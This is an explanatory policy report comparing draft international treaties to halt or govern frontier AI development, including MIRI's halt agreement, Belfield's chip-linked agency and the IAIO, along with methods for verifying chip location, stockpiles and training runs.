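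A party must admit inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours of a call from the smaller Council, up to 20 times a year. But the Council has a serious flaw: it acts only by consensus, so China and the United States could each block inspections on their own territory. On the IAEA's Board, a suspected country can be outvoted. The draft compensates by having both powers run their own verification with their intelligence services, and by obliging the technical body to give them all the information it holds. That may reassure the two powers, which would trust their own intelligence services more than any agency, but a third country would have to rely on what the two powers told it.

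### The ban on research

Article VIII restricts research into better methods for training general-purpose AI, ways to spread training across unmonitored sites, AI chip manufacturing, and faster or more efficient chip designs. The technical body would sort projects into *controlled* research, which governments monitor, and *prohibited* research, which nobody may conduct, fund, teach or publish. Work on particular applications, such as diagnosing disease or discovering drugs, would remain unrestricted if it did not advance AI's general abilities. Each party would need a national agency to punish violations. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers and place auditors in high-risk organisations.

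The paper calls restricting research "normally a bad idea" but includes it because a limit on computation loosens as methods improve. It uses an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in three years a lawful run of 10²⁴ FLOP would match an earlier run of 2.7 × 10²⁵, more than OpenAI used to train GPT-4. The paper sets its limits with the methods of mid-2025 in mind. By December 2026, a developer would need only about 2.3 × 10²³ FLOP to match what 10²⁴ could do in August 2025, so the limit has already lost much of its safety margin.

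Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind most language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven, equal to nearly two years of progress at the usual rate. Researchers might also find an approach to AI that needs few chips, and chip monitoring would then be of little use.

In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on an earlier draft, Scher (2025) said that the idea of governments banning research is "only a little crazy", because they already forbid some kinds. The written draft gives examples of restrictions. Since 1946, American law has treated information about making nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone creates it, even outside government. The United States restricted exports of encryption technology until 1996. In 1975, biologists meeting at Asilomar, California, agreed not to carry out certain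 dangerous experiments with recombinant DNA.

These precedents are weaker than they look. The Supreme Court has never fully tested the nuclear secrecy rule, since the government dropped its 1979 case against a magazine that planned to describe the hydrogen bomb. Strong encryption spread around the world despite the export rules. Private companies do most AI research, and much of it is already public. Scher and colleagues accept that a precedent shows a measure is feasible but does not guarantee that it will work.

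A better argument for the research ban is that few people now do the work that advances frontier AI. The draft puts the technical staff of the top AI companies at about 5,000, with perhaps a few hundred people critical to the most advanced models. Most of them want a legal job, a salary and colleagues. If governments ended funding and publication, many would presumably turn to other work, and the draft favors having governments help pay for the change. But tens of millions of people may have at least basic technical knowledge of AI, and a small group with ordinary computers could work unnoticed. Scher called verification of the research ban one of the weak points of the plan. The ban would probably slow progress a great deal, but it could not guarantee that progress would stop.

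It might also slow the safety research that the halt is supposed to allow time for, because a method that makes an AI system follow instructions more reliably can also make it more capable. The technical body could make exceptions for such work, and its Research Controls division, with a representative from every party, would advise researchers on which work is allowed. These officials would have to predict which results would be dangerous before the research was done.

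### Countries that stay out, and countries that leave

If only cautious countries halted AI development, the most reckless ones could take the lead. MIRI discusses this problem in a separate post, along with some less obvious dangers. Researchers might move to a country outside the agreement, and a government inside it might hide a project there. Companies not bound by the rules could also undercut those that obey them, and the compliant companies would then lobby their own governments against joining.

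MIRI's draft deals with countries that don't join mainly by keeping chips from them. It presumes that parties will refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking machines to non-parties. If the United States, China and their close allies all joined, MIRI expects that no country outside the treaty could make state-of-the-art AI chips. Chips already in those countries would wear out or become obsolete. A researcher who moved abroad would still be under the ban and could face arrest. Countries that joined would get access to supervised computing power, and the poorer ones would also get technical help. Non-parties could face sanctions, including import bans on their AI services.

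This answer is strong as long as dangerous AI needs thousands of chips that only a few companies can make. It weakens as methods improve, and it fails if a major chip producer stays out. Scher and colleagues estimate that an agreement between only the United States and China, without enforcement elsewhere, would hold until the next competitor caught up, probably in a couple of years.

A party could leave on twelve months' notice, but during that year it would have to destroy its covered chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment, or send them abroad to a place that the Council approves. The draft counts any chip made with 28-nanometre technology or better as advanced, which includes many chips for ordinary electronics. A government that gave notice in order to build superintelligence would have little reason to comply, so the exit rules ultimately depend on the threat of force.

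Article XII explicitly allows a party to take *Protective Actions* if there is credible evidence that any state, inside or outside the agreement, is trying to build superintelligence. These include cyberattacks, seizure of chips and military strikes on AI facilities. Except in an emergency, the party should try sanctions and diplomacy first. It must keep the action proportionate, explain it publicly, annex no territory and stop once the danger has passed. Other parties promise not to retaliate.

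The legal basis is doubtful. A treaty cannot take away the rights of a country that never accepted it. Article XII invokes the self-defence clause of the UN Charter, but that clause refers to an armed attack, and a training run is not an armed attack in any ordinary sense, even if its result might be worse than one. The promise not to retaliate binds only parties, and the target may well be a non-party and may have nuclear weapons.

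A government could also use the article as a pretext for a strike. One party may strike without the Council's approval, and the Council reviews the strike afterwards. If the attacker is the United States or China, it could presumably block a finding against itself.

Scher and colleagues reply that states already act against threats they consider grave, whatever the treaties say, and cite the Israeli and American air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. In their view, written rules would make the threat clearer to a government tempted to race and would put some limits on the response. This is a fair case for having rules, but it does not show that the threat would work. MIRI's post offers North Korea as a good example of how to treat a country that defies the world, yet the commentary on the draft concedes that sanctions did not stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons. The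 nuclear order survived that failure, but by Scher and colleagues' own reasoning, the world would not survive a comparable failure with superintelligence. Their plan therefore depends much more on denying chips than on punishing those who get them.

### The costs that MIRI concedes

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would give up beneficial AI and the American lead, create openings for authoritarian rule, risk leaks of sensitive information and cause losses in industry and financial markets. They accept these drawbacks because they think racing towards superintelligence is more dangerous.

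The lost benefits could be very large. Existing models and specialised tools would remain, but general-purpose AI would largely stop improving, possibly for decades. Under the proposal, the restrictions would end only after researchers had built a years-long record of solving alignment problems, meaning problems of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. There would also need to be agreement that the methods work on superintelligence, and strong protection against misuse. Scher compared the industry at stake with the one that made ozone-destroying gases before governments banned them in the 1980s. That industry had annual sales of about $10 billion, while Nvidia's shares alone were worth $4 trillion in August 2025. Sales and share values measure different things, but the gap is still enormous.

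Scher and colleagues argue that no other industry may run a 10 per cent risk of killing everyone. That argument is enough for a government that accepts the figure and believes a halt would greatly reduce the risk. A government that finds loss of control implausible would see the agreement as giving up decades of medical and economic progress for very little benefit. Scher and colleagues add that a pause of about five years might also reduce the risk substantially, though they doubt it would be long enough.

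They admit the risk of authoritarianism, since governments could abuse centralised data centres and lists of researchers. But they think the present course is worse, because whoever first built an obedient superintelligence, possibly a group of one to ten people, might gain unrivalled power. Here they assume that the builders could control the superintelligence, though elsewhere they consider that unlikely. Their reply is therefore most convincing to readers who think control is possible, and those readers have less reason to support the halt.

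The American lead is easier to give up if it is short, and Scher argued that racing ahead of China would leave the United States only a couple of months to solve every safety problem. To protect secrets, the draft offers supervised access and lighter physical inspection of military sites, and it forbids inspectors to take storage devices away. These protections are hard to reconcile with the rule that the technical body must share everything it receives with the United States and China, because an American developer could reasonably fear that China would get its training code.

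### Three other drafts

Other authors have made different choices about when to stop AI development and whom to trust. Two of their drafts date from 2023 and are now mainly of historical interest. One is Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil's proposed cap on computation, and *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) gives the full text. The other is Tolga Bilge's Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation. A third draft, from 2025, is the Conditional AI Safety Treaty of Scholefield and colleagues, who also describe Bilge's plan in their review.

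| Draft | What stops a project | Threshold | Agency | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil (2023) | Crossing the upper threshold | Ban above 10²⁴ FLOP; safeguards above 10²¹ | Parties promise to negotiate one | National law; reports of suspects to the UN Security Council |
| Bilge (2023) | Crossing a threshold | Joint laboratory only above 10²³ FLOP; nobody above 2.5 × 10²⁵ | A commission and a joint laboratory | The review describes no penalties |
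| Scholefield and colleagues (2025) | A finding of unacceptable risk | AI safety institutes set it; above it, audits | Network of national AI safety institutes | Each state halts projects on its own territory |

Miotti's text is stricter than MIRI's in one respect, because it forbids parties to possess or use any system above 10²⁴ FLOP, as well as to build one. By mid-2025 that would have outlawed dozens of models, many of them already public. Its provisions for implementation are much more limited. Governments would report their own large stocks of chips, rehearse the emergency shutdown of a dangerous project and settle disputes by negotiation. The treaty would take effect 60 days after the second ratification, so any two countries could bring it into force without the United States or China. A party could leave on six months' notice.

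Under Bilge's plan, only a Joint AI Safety Laboratory could build models between the two thresholds, and it would also study how to align them. This would remove the race between companies and might attract governments that want a share in the results. But the models would be no safer to build unless the laboratory knew how to control them. Scholefield and colleagues give no such exemption to an international research institute.

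The Existential Risk Observatory's draft treaty starts with audits. A developer above the threshold would have its models, security and management audited, whether the project was private or public, civilian or military. National AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would examine the models during development. Accredited private firms could audit the security and management. The group's *new ai safety treaty paper out* traces the idea to an article the group published in *Time* in 2024.

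Governments that will not accept a halt today might accept a promise to halt on evidence of danger, but the institutes might not recognise the danger in time. Scholefield and colleagues report that the tests are immature, and that Britain's institute has said they cannot certify a system as safe. Their text also leaves the burden of proof unclear. One sentence requires the institutes to be convinced that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, while the next requires a pause if they determine that it does. A model that nobody can assess confidently could not go ahead under the first rule but could under the second. The most sensitive tests may be open only to the institute of the developer's own country, so each government would often be deciding such cases for its own companies.

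## How would a separate AI agency and chip agreement work together?

Belfield proposes two institutions to do the work that MIRI's draft gives to one. An International AI Agency (IAIA) would write safety standards for frontier AI, check whether companies and governments met them, and help more countries benefit from the technology. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, member countries would refuse to export large quantities of advanced AI chips to any country that violated the agency's standards. Belfield wrote the plan in September 2024 and posted it online in 2025.

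### What each institution would do

The agency's standards would cover how developers judge the risk of a training run before they start it, how they test the finished model, and how well they protect the weights from theft. RAND, an American research organisation, has already defined five levels of security for AI developers, and the top two are for resisting attacks by states. When Belfield wrote, no company had reached the third level, which should stop criminal gangs and dishonest employees.

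National regulators would do most of the daily work. The plan starts from duties that governments had begun to place on companies by 2024, such as reporting large training runs in advance and sharing the results of safety tests. These duties would become stricter over time. Companies could have to get approval for a training run instead of only giving notice, and a regulator could block the release of a model that failed its tests. President Trump ended one of the original duties in January 2025 when he revoked Biden's executive order, which had required companies to report the largest training runs to the federal government.

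The promise of chips would mean little to most countries. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a finding that only 30 countries host public cloud services with GPUs, the type of processor that includes Nvidia's AI chips. A country that could never afford a large data centre would gain more from the agency's training programmes and shared computing. The agency would probably need to offer these benefits to attract many members.

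The Secure Chips Agreement would be narrow by comparison. Belfield and co-authors estimated that the most advanced AI chips make up less than 1 per cent of high-end chips and roughly one in 400,000 of all chips, so the agreement would not cover phones, cars or office computers. It would need the active support of only five suppliers: the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea.

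### One importer's path through the system

An imaginary country, Arvenia, makes no advanced chips and wants 50,000 of them for a new data centre. It first joins the agency and promises to follow the agency's standards and keep track of its own chips. Its parliament then passes a law requiring companies to notify a new regulator before any training run above 10²⁶ FLOP, protect their model weights, report how they use large data centres, and submit finished models for testing.

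The agency assesses the law and how well the regulator applies it. At first it would mostly compare companies' promises with what they published and with independent test results. Later it might query chips remotely, or send inspectors to check a random sample for tampering. If Arvenia passes, the exporting governments license the sale and record the chips in a register.

Two years later, an Arvenian company trains a model above the threshold without telling anyone. If the regulator stopped the run and punished the company, Arvenia would presumably keep its chip supply, because its rules would be working. But if the regulator knew and did nothing, the agency would report that Arvenia no longer complies, and the exporters would stop issuing licences.

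The 50,000 chips already in Arvenia keep running, so the penalty affects the country only as they age. Gomes cites an estimate that hardware costs fall by about 30 per cent a year. At that rate, the same computing power would cost about a third as much after three years (0.7³ ≈ 0.34), so Arvenia's competitors could buy nearly three times as much for the same money. This would hurt a commercial AI industry, but it would not stop a company from finishing a dangerous training run that takes three months. For a faster penalty, Belfield suggests chips that slow down or stop unless they regularly receive a new electronic permit.

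Arvenia could regain its supply by enforcing its law and letting the agency confirm the change. Belfield says that exclusion need not be permanent and that members can reassess a country, but gives no procedure or waiting period. The plan also requires that a country first be "determined to be compliant", but does not make clear whether the agency or the exporting governments would have the final word. If the exporters had it, they could keep supplying a friendly country despite a bad report, much as nuclear suppliers waived their own rule for India in 2008. If the agency had it, access to chips would depend on the agency's voting rules, which the plan does not describe.

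The arrangement copies Article III.2 of the NPT, except that the whole country would be judged from the start, a practice nuclear suppliers adopted only in 1992.

Neither the nuclear rule nor the chip rule puts much pressure on the suppliers. If American regulators ignored a breach by an American company, the obvious penalty would be for Taiwan to stop making chips for Nvidia. But Taiwan would be very unlikely to do that because it relies on the United States for its defence.

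### The planned phases and the steps taken since 2024

Belfield expected each institution to grow in stages, perhaps over decades.

| Phase | International AI Agency | Secure Chips Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | National institutes test the frontier models of 2025 | Suppliers give chips unique identities and list them in a register |
| 2 | The institutes share data and methods through a network | Sellers document each transfer, and auditors make random checks |
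| 3 | Governments agree on standards at AI summits | Manufacturers build security features into new chips |
| 4 | The agency begins monitoring, at first remotely | Members withhold chips from countries outside the agency |
| 5 | Inspectors try out visits to data centres | |

Of the four chip phases, only the last needs an agreement about AI safety. The other three would improve export controls that the United States and its allies already want for other reasons. Governments could therefore prepare the agreement for years before deciding whether to adopt it.

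The agency's first phase has largely happened, since the British and American institutes tested several leading models in 2025. The network in the second phase also exists. It first met in November 2024 and has since moved away from the language of safety. During 2025, Britain renamed its body the AI Security Institute, the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and in December the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. As its new name suggests, the network compares testing methods, and it is still far from being an agency that can find a country in breach.

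The third phase soon ran into trouble. At the 2024 Seoul summit, governments said they would work on thresholds for severe AI risk and aimed to have proposals ready for the next summit, in Paris. That summit, held in February 2025, produced no agreed thresholds, and the United States and Britain declined to sign its declaration.

Chip controls have developed much further, but as American policy rather than an international agreement. Export Compliance Daily (2024) described an American scheme that lets approved foreign data centres receive advanced chips without a separate licence for each shipment. This is a kind of certification, but for companies instead of countries. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs American export controls, came closer to Belfield's bargain with its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a rule covering chip sales worldwide.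 According to *Tougher export controls new license exceptions aim to protect AI*, the rule was designed to give access to destinations that accepted certain safety and security conditions. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, and the United States never enforced it.

The next large change favoured China. In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption that the United States would refuse to license exports of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China. Officials now decide case by case. The seller must show that American customers will not face shortages, and may ship to China at most half as many units as it has shipped for use in the United States. An American laboratory must test samples, and the buyer must screen anyone who would use the chips remotely.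 None of these conditions requires China to regulate frontier AI. The United States thus gave China some of the access that a Secure Chips Agreement would have offered in return for safeguards.

In November 2026 the controls became stricter again. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that will provide a significant amount of computing power to a company headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo. It also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because buyers there might pass them on. American-owned companies in those five countries are exempt if the exporter files reports. Governments that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or new limits on chip supplies.

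That last threat resembles the fourth phase of the Secure Chips Agreement, in which a country loses chips because of what it lets companies do. But the offence here is helping China get American computing power, so how well a country regulates AI would not determine whether it keeps its supply or needs a licence.

Frequent changes to American terms are also a problem. A government that spends two years building a regulator in return for chips needs to know that the bargain will still hold when the regulator opens. The terms changed in January 2025, May 2025, January 2026 and November 2026. The United States has also suspended a rule on companies affiliated with firms on its restricted lists, first under a trade truce with China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged that suspension to January 2027.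 A treaty would make such changes harder, which is a good reason to want one, but the United States would have to give up a useful bargaining tool.

### Certifying countries instead of monitoring companies

A year before Belfield's paper, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) proposed an International AI Organization (IAIO) in *International Governance of Civilian AI*. The IAIO would examine a country's regulator and certify the whole jurisdiction if the regulator met international minimum standards. The regulator would normally deal with companies. The proposal draws on the UN agencies for aviation and shipping, and on the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which grades countries on their defences against money laundering.

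To earn a certificate, a country might have to license training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, the companies that carry them out, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. A small country without the necessary experts could ask the IAIO to monitor its companies.

The main argument for this design is that it helps protect developers' secrets. Anyone who checks a frontier model thoroughly may learn how it was built and could take that knowledge to a rival. Trager and colleagues would reduce this risk by keeping international staff out of the leading companies. They also point out that IAEA inspectors under the NPT verify only the declarations of states without nuclear weapons, so the IAEA offers little precedent for inspecting the most advanced powers.

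However, the IAIO would depend heavily on what national regulators told it. If Arvenia's government had secretly approved the illegal training run, it would also control most of the evidence. The proposal also leaves out AI that states build for their armed forces or intelligence services, so a government could escape the rules by moving a project into a military programme.

Belfield's agency would monitor companies and data centres itself, but Belfield describes the difference between the two plans as one of degree. That seems right, because the Secure Chips Agreement requires a verdict on a country, so the agency would have to turn what it learned about particular companies into a judgement of their government.

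Under the IAIO plan, certified countries would refuse to import goods made with the help of AI from uncertified countries, and they could also refuse to sell those countries chips. Trager and colleagues suggest making these bans a condition of certification. International penalties are often weak because each government hopes that another will bear the cost of imposing them. Under this rule, a government that didn't enforce the bans would risk losing its own certification. However, if a very large market left the system, others might follow.

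An import ban could put pressure on a country that makes its own chips, which an export ban cannot do. However, it would be hard to apply because customs officers, who can identify a chip, cannot tell from a finished car whether an AI model helped to design it.

The record of the existing bodies is encouraging but does not prove much. Trager and colleagues report that the share of countries complying with FATF's recommendations rose from 36 per cent in 2012 to 76 per cent in 2022, but acknowledge that it is hard to measure whether money laundering has fallen. They also note that civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019 even though traffic grew enormously, but better aircraft must explain much of that drop.

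### How strong is the chip lever?

Both plans assume that governments can keep chips from countries that break the rules. This is more plausible because the chip industry is concentrated in a few allied countries, and because chips become outdated too quickly for a stockpile to keep a country competitive for long. Gomes cites 2025 data in which the United States had about three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance and China about 15 per cent.

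Smuggling is a larger problem than it seemed when Belfield called diversion "relatively small and insignificant". Gomes describes a network that American prosecutors broke up in 2025. It had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips in about eight months. At the 2025 price of H100s, that is around 5,000 chips. Running together at half their top speed, they could repeat GPT-4's training in less than seven weeks.

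The total is far larger. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, estimates that restricted Nvidia chips that together need more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). If an H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, that equals roughly a million H100s. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) also mentions reports that Nvidia made $12 billion in deals with a company called Megaspeed and that some of the chips may have gone on to China.

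A country can also use chips without importing them. After losing its licence, Arvenia could rent computing power from a data centre in a country that still complied, and a rule about shipments would not stop it. Belfield partly anticipated this by proposing that members share reports on large cloud customers. The American rule of November 2026 goes further by making the supply of chips depend on who will use them remotely. Data centres that already served Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence. According to AIAIAI.FYI, SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion in cloud business that customers have delayed or cancelled since the rule came out. This suggests that renting had become a major route around the controls.

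Chinese production is the hardest of these problems to solve by treaty. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 advanced AI chips that year. Output has probably grown since then. Even at half the speed of an H100, 200,000 chips would equal 100,000 H100s, which could repeat GPT-4's training in a little over two days if they ran together at the same efficiency. China has enough chips for training runs that MIRI's treaty would forbid, though it may still have too few to compete at the frontier and serve hundreds of millions of users.

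Gomes argues that restrictions without a supervised alternative push demand towards smugglers and foreign providers, where nobody can monitor it. This objection is stronger against a plain embargo than against Belfield's plan, which offers chips to any country that accepts the rules, but it still applies to governments that do not want supervision. Developers can also get around restrictions by training models more efficiently. In January 2025, DeepSeek, a Chinese company working under export restrictions, released a model that it said rivalled leading systems at a fraction of the cost. Belfield accepts that the case for chip-based institutions would be much weaker if better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, reduced the need for large clusters.

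How much leakage a chip agreement can tolerate depends on its aim. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes using export controls, production limits and restrictions built into chips to stop all training above a threshold. One undetected cluster of a few thousand chips could defeat that system. Belfield wants to give countries a reason to regulate, which only requires other ways of getting chips to be expensive and unreliable. This incentive is probably strong enough to influence a country like Arvenia, but it is much less likely to change the policy of a great power with its own chip factories.

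### Starting without China

Belfield thinks the agency would probably begin as a group of American allies, because the United States and China distrust each other, China objects to the chip controls, and the allies would worry about Chinese spying through the agency. *International AI Institutions* notes that small groups such as the G7 can often act faster because their members already agree on more. Trager and colleagues would also accept a small founding group. They expect its members to share sensitive information more readily, but warn that other countries would see its standards as less legitimate.

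An allied agency could still give companies one set of rules across many countries, stop a wealthy chip importer from attracting developers with lax regulation, and practise monitoring where governments are willing to help. A government worried mainly about misuse, or about careless developers in countries with weak rules, might think the agency worthwhile even if China never joined.

The agency would do much less about the race between the United States and China. Its members would learn nothing new about Chinese training runs, while their own companies followed rules that Chinese competitors could ignore. Ordinarily they might tolerate this, since Belfield expects compliance to cost only a small fraction of what developers spend. It would be harder to tolerate if a regulator wanted to refuse an important training run as too dangerous. The government would then have to hold back its own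 company without knowing whether a Chinese company was about to start a similar run, and it would be under great pressure to let the run go ahead.

Nuclear history offers only limited support for starting without the main rival. The NPT began without China or France, and both joined in 1992. But they joined as recognised nuclear powers and did not have to give up their weapons. The IAEA, the closer model for Belfield's agency, included the Soviet Union from the beginning.

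Belfield argues that the Secure Chips Agreement would be fairer to China than an embargo, because China could regain access to chips by accepting safeguards. This was a substantial offer in 2024, but since January 2026 Chinese buyers have been able to seek H200s under American licences without accepting such safeguards. The agreement would now have to offer better chips than the H200 to interest China, and that offer would lose value as Chinese chips improved.

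## What could an AI agency verify?

A treaty can usefully forbid only what its agency can detect in time to prevent harm. Inspectors who discover a breach after a developer has finished training a dangerous model may be too late.

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart assume a government might spend billions of dollars on a forbidden project and possibly billions more hiding it. They want verification and enforcement to make cheating many times harder, for instance by making a forbidden training run take more than 100 times as long, so that a three-month run would take more than 25 years. Most of the methods they review would need years of development, but they think physical access can often make up for missing technology, so inspectors could start soon if governments let them in.

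An agency would have to confirm that operators use their declared AI chips as they claim and that nobody is using undeclared chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats these as separate problems. The IAEA's experience in Iraq supports this distinction, because its inspectors checked the declared material there but missed the secret programme.

*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) looks for AI equivalents of 24 tools that the IAEA uses to assess nuclear programmes. The IAEA keeps a database of news reports, scientific papers and company announcements. Krawec rates an AI version as highly feasible, because independent researchers could build it without anyone's permission. Voluntary reporting by developers gets a medium rating, because companies already publish some information about their models but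 would have to agree to publish more. A compulsory inventory of the hardware in each data centre gets a low rating, because no body has the power to demand it. But a treaty would need the inventory most, because a government that intends to cheat will not volunteer the evidence.

### Chip production and ownership

New chips are the easiest thing to track. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out that three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need, one makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits, and one, TSMC, makes almost all the advanced processors. Inspectors could count chips at the factory and follow each one through packaging, testing and delivery. Scher and Thiergart estimate that fewer than 20 factories make leading AI chips, and think that monitoring the supply chain could probably prevent secret production for years.

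Scher and Thiergart also estimate that a register of each chip's owner and location could be ready in less than a year. This is more optimistic than Krawec's rating of the inventory, mainly because they assume that governments already want an agreement.

Listing the chips already in use is harder. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI, a research organisation, has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributes 1.1 million of the rest to China and 3.4 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Investigators could probably trace many of these too, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for. Although that is only 5 per cent of the total, a million H100s working together at half their top speed would perform 10²⁵ operations in under three hours.

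A register would expose few secrets. The agency would learn how much computing power each company has, which is commercially sensitive but does not reveal how to build a model. Factory visits could reveal more, because chipmakers guard their production methods. Governments might also object to listing chips that belong to their armed forces or intelligence services.

### Where the chips are

In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) compare ways the United States could check within about a year that exported chips have stayed where they should be. They rate visits to data centres as highly effective but intrusive and expensive. Smugglers can also try to fool the inspectors. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men connected with the server maker Super Micro over an alleged scheme to show inspectors dummy servers after the real ones had gone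 to China. Inspectors therefore need to read the equipment's serial numbers and also test that it works.

The agency could check chips less intrusively, without entering the owner's building, by picking serial numbers at random and giving the owner 24 to 48 hours to deliver those chips to a nearby office, such as an embassy. If a tenth of a company's chips had gone missing, a random sample of 30 would have about a 96 per cent chance (1 − 0.9³⁰) of including at least one missing chip.

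An agency could also check locations remotely, by timing how long a chip takes to reply to a trusted server. No signal travels faster than light, so if the reply arrives after a time t, the chip can be no farther away than

d = ct / 2

where c is the speed of light, about 300 km per millisecond, and the division by two allows for the journey out and back. A round trip of one millisecond means at most 150 km. Around a server in Singapore, a circle of that radius takes in parts of Malaysia and Indonesia, so the test could not show which of the three countries a chip was in. It would rule out China, because even the island of Hainan is more than 1,800 km away and a reply from there would take at least 12 milliseconds. A slow reply proves much less, since the network may be busy or someone may have delayed the signal.

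Engineers have already tried a simple version of location checking on H100 chips. The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips* describes optional tracking software that Nvidia planned to offer first for its newer Blackwell chips. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the software would cost under $1 million to develop and the servers between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year to run. In March 2026 the Foreign Affairs Committee of the US House of Representatives unanimously approved a bill that would require location checks on exported AI chips.

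Scher and Thiergart expected this method to take two to four years, partly because they assumed a stronger opponent. The chip proves its identity with a secret key stored inside it, and a government that extracted the key could make another device answer in its place. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose identifying each chip by features of its hardware. They reached up to 100 per cent accuracy, but only in small-scale tests. Timing checks are therefore probably much closer to being useful against smugglers than against a great power. They reveal little more than a chip's rough location, which makes them easier for a government to accept than inspectors.

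All these methods start from a list of known chips, so an agency would need other ways to find a secret data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably find sites with at least 10,000 H100s, which use about 10 megawatts, because their cooling equipment is unusually large for the size of the building. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or a hotel, and 100 fit in a 12-metre container. In one test, a program that searched satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all the smaller ones. The 10,000-chip threshold comes from a single analysis, and intelligence agencies may do better. But if a government were actively hiding its sites, nobody could fully rule out one with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

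How much a hidden site matters depends on how quickly it could train a forbidden model. Dividing the computation by the cluster's working speed, as for MIRI's 16-chip limit, gives the time. For a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP and 1,000 H100s running at half their top speed,

t = 10²⁵ / (1,000 × 2 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5) = 10⁷ seconds

or about 116 days. A cluster of 100,000 chips would need 10⁵ seconds, or about 28 hours. The table gives the times for other sizes and thresholds.

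| H100s in the cluster | Could satellites find it? | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁵ FLOP | Time to 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | No | 116 days | 3 years | 32 years |
| 1,000 | Probably not | 12 days | 116 days | 3 years |
| 10,000 | Usually, unless someone hides it | 28 hours | 12 days | 116 days |
| 100,000 | Yes, and it is difficult to hide | 3 hours | 28 hours | 12 days |

A stricter treaty would be considerably harder to verify. With a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP, the agency would have nearly four months to learn of the 1,000-chip cluster from an informer or a suspicious purchase, but it would have only 12 days with a limit of 10²⁴.

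### What the chips are computing

At a declared data centre, inspectors would have to distinguish forbidden training from permitted work, such as answering customers' questions. In one method, the operator logs every job, and the agency repeats a sample of the jobs in a data centre that both sides trust and checks that the results match. The agency also adds up the chip-hours to see whether those left unexplained would be enough for a forbidden run.

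This remainder has to be very small. Suppose the operator of a site with 10,000 H100s accounts for 95 per cent of its chip-hours over 30 days. The missing 5 per cent equals 500 chips running for the whole month, which at half speed is about 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, enough to break MIRI's limit. Nuclear material accounting has the same problem in big plants.

Repeating jobs also requires access to code and model weights, which a government might guard as closely as the location of its nuclear weapons. Ideally, the trusted data centre would report only whether a job matched its description. But no such data centre exists yet, and each side would have to be sure the other had not tampered with it.

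Scher and Thiergart describe a promising alternative that needs no access to code. Training a large model requires chips to exchange huge amounts of data, while answering questions in text requires far less. Inspectors could therefore divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. They would use cameras and visits to check that nobody had changed the wiring. This would require only minor changes to existing technology. However, the limits might prevent some permitted work with images and video, and they might not stop new training methods that need less communication.

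Inspectors could also measure electricity use and other outward signs of what the chips are doing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that this works well when the operator cooperates, but that nobody has systematically tested it against an operator who disguises the work. The method would be more reliable if inspectors first recorded the pattern of an approved job while they had temporary access to the code, after which they would need only the measurements.

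Other methods would put monitoring devices beside the chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record evidence of all the data entering and leaving a cluster without relying on a processor that both sides trust. The agency would still need a way to judge from these records whether the work was allowed. Scher and Thiergart also discuss a secure processor that shares a tamper-proof box with the AI chip and checks its activity. Engineers could probably design and test one version in under two years, then would need about another year to manufacture it and fit it to existing chips.

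Baker and colleagues think states could eventually build six largely independent layers of verification. Three rely on technology: security features in the chips, devices that tap the connections between them, and sensors for things such as power use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence work. A complete version of any one layer might be enough to verify compliance, so a cheating state would have to evade all six. For now, a state could probably evade the three technical layers, and nobody knows how well the human ones would work against a loyal and secretive team.

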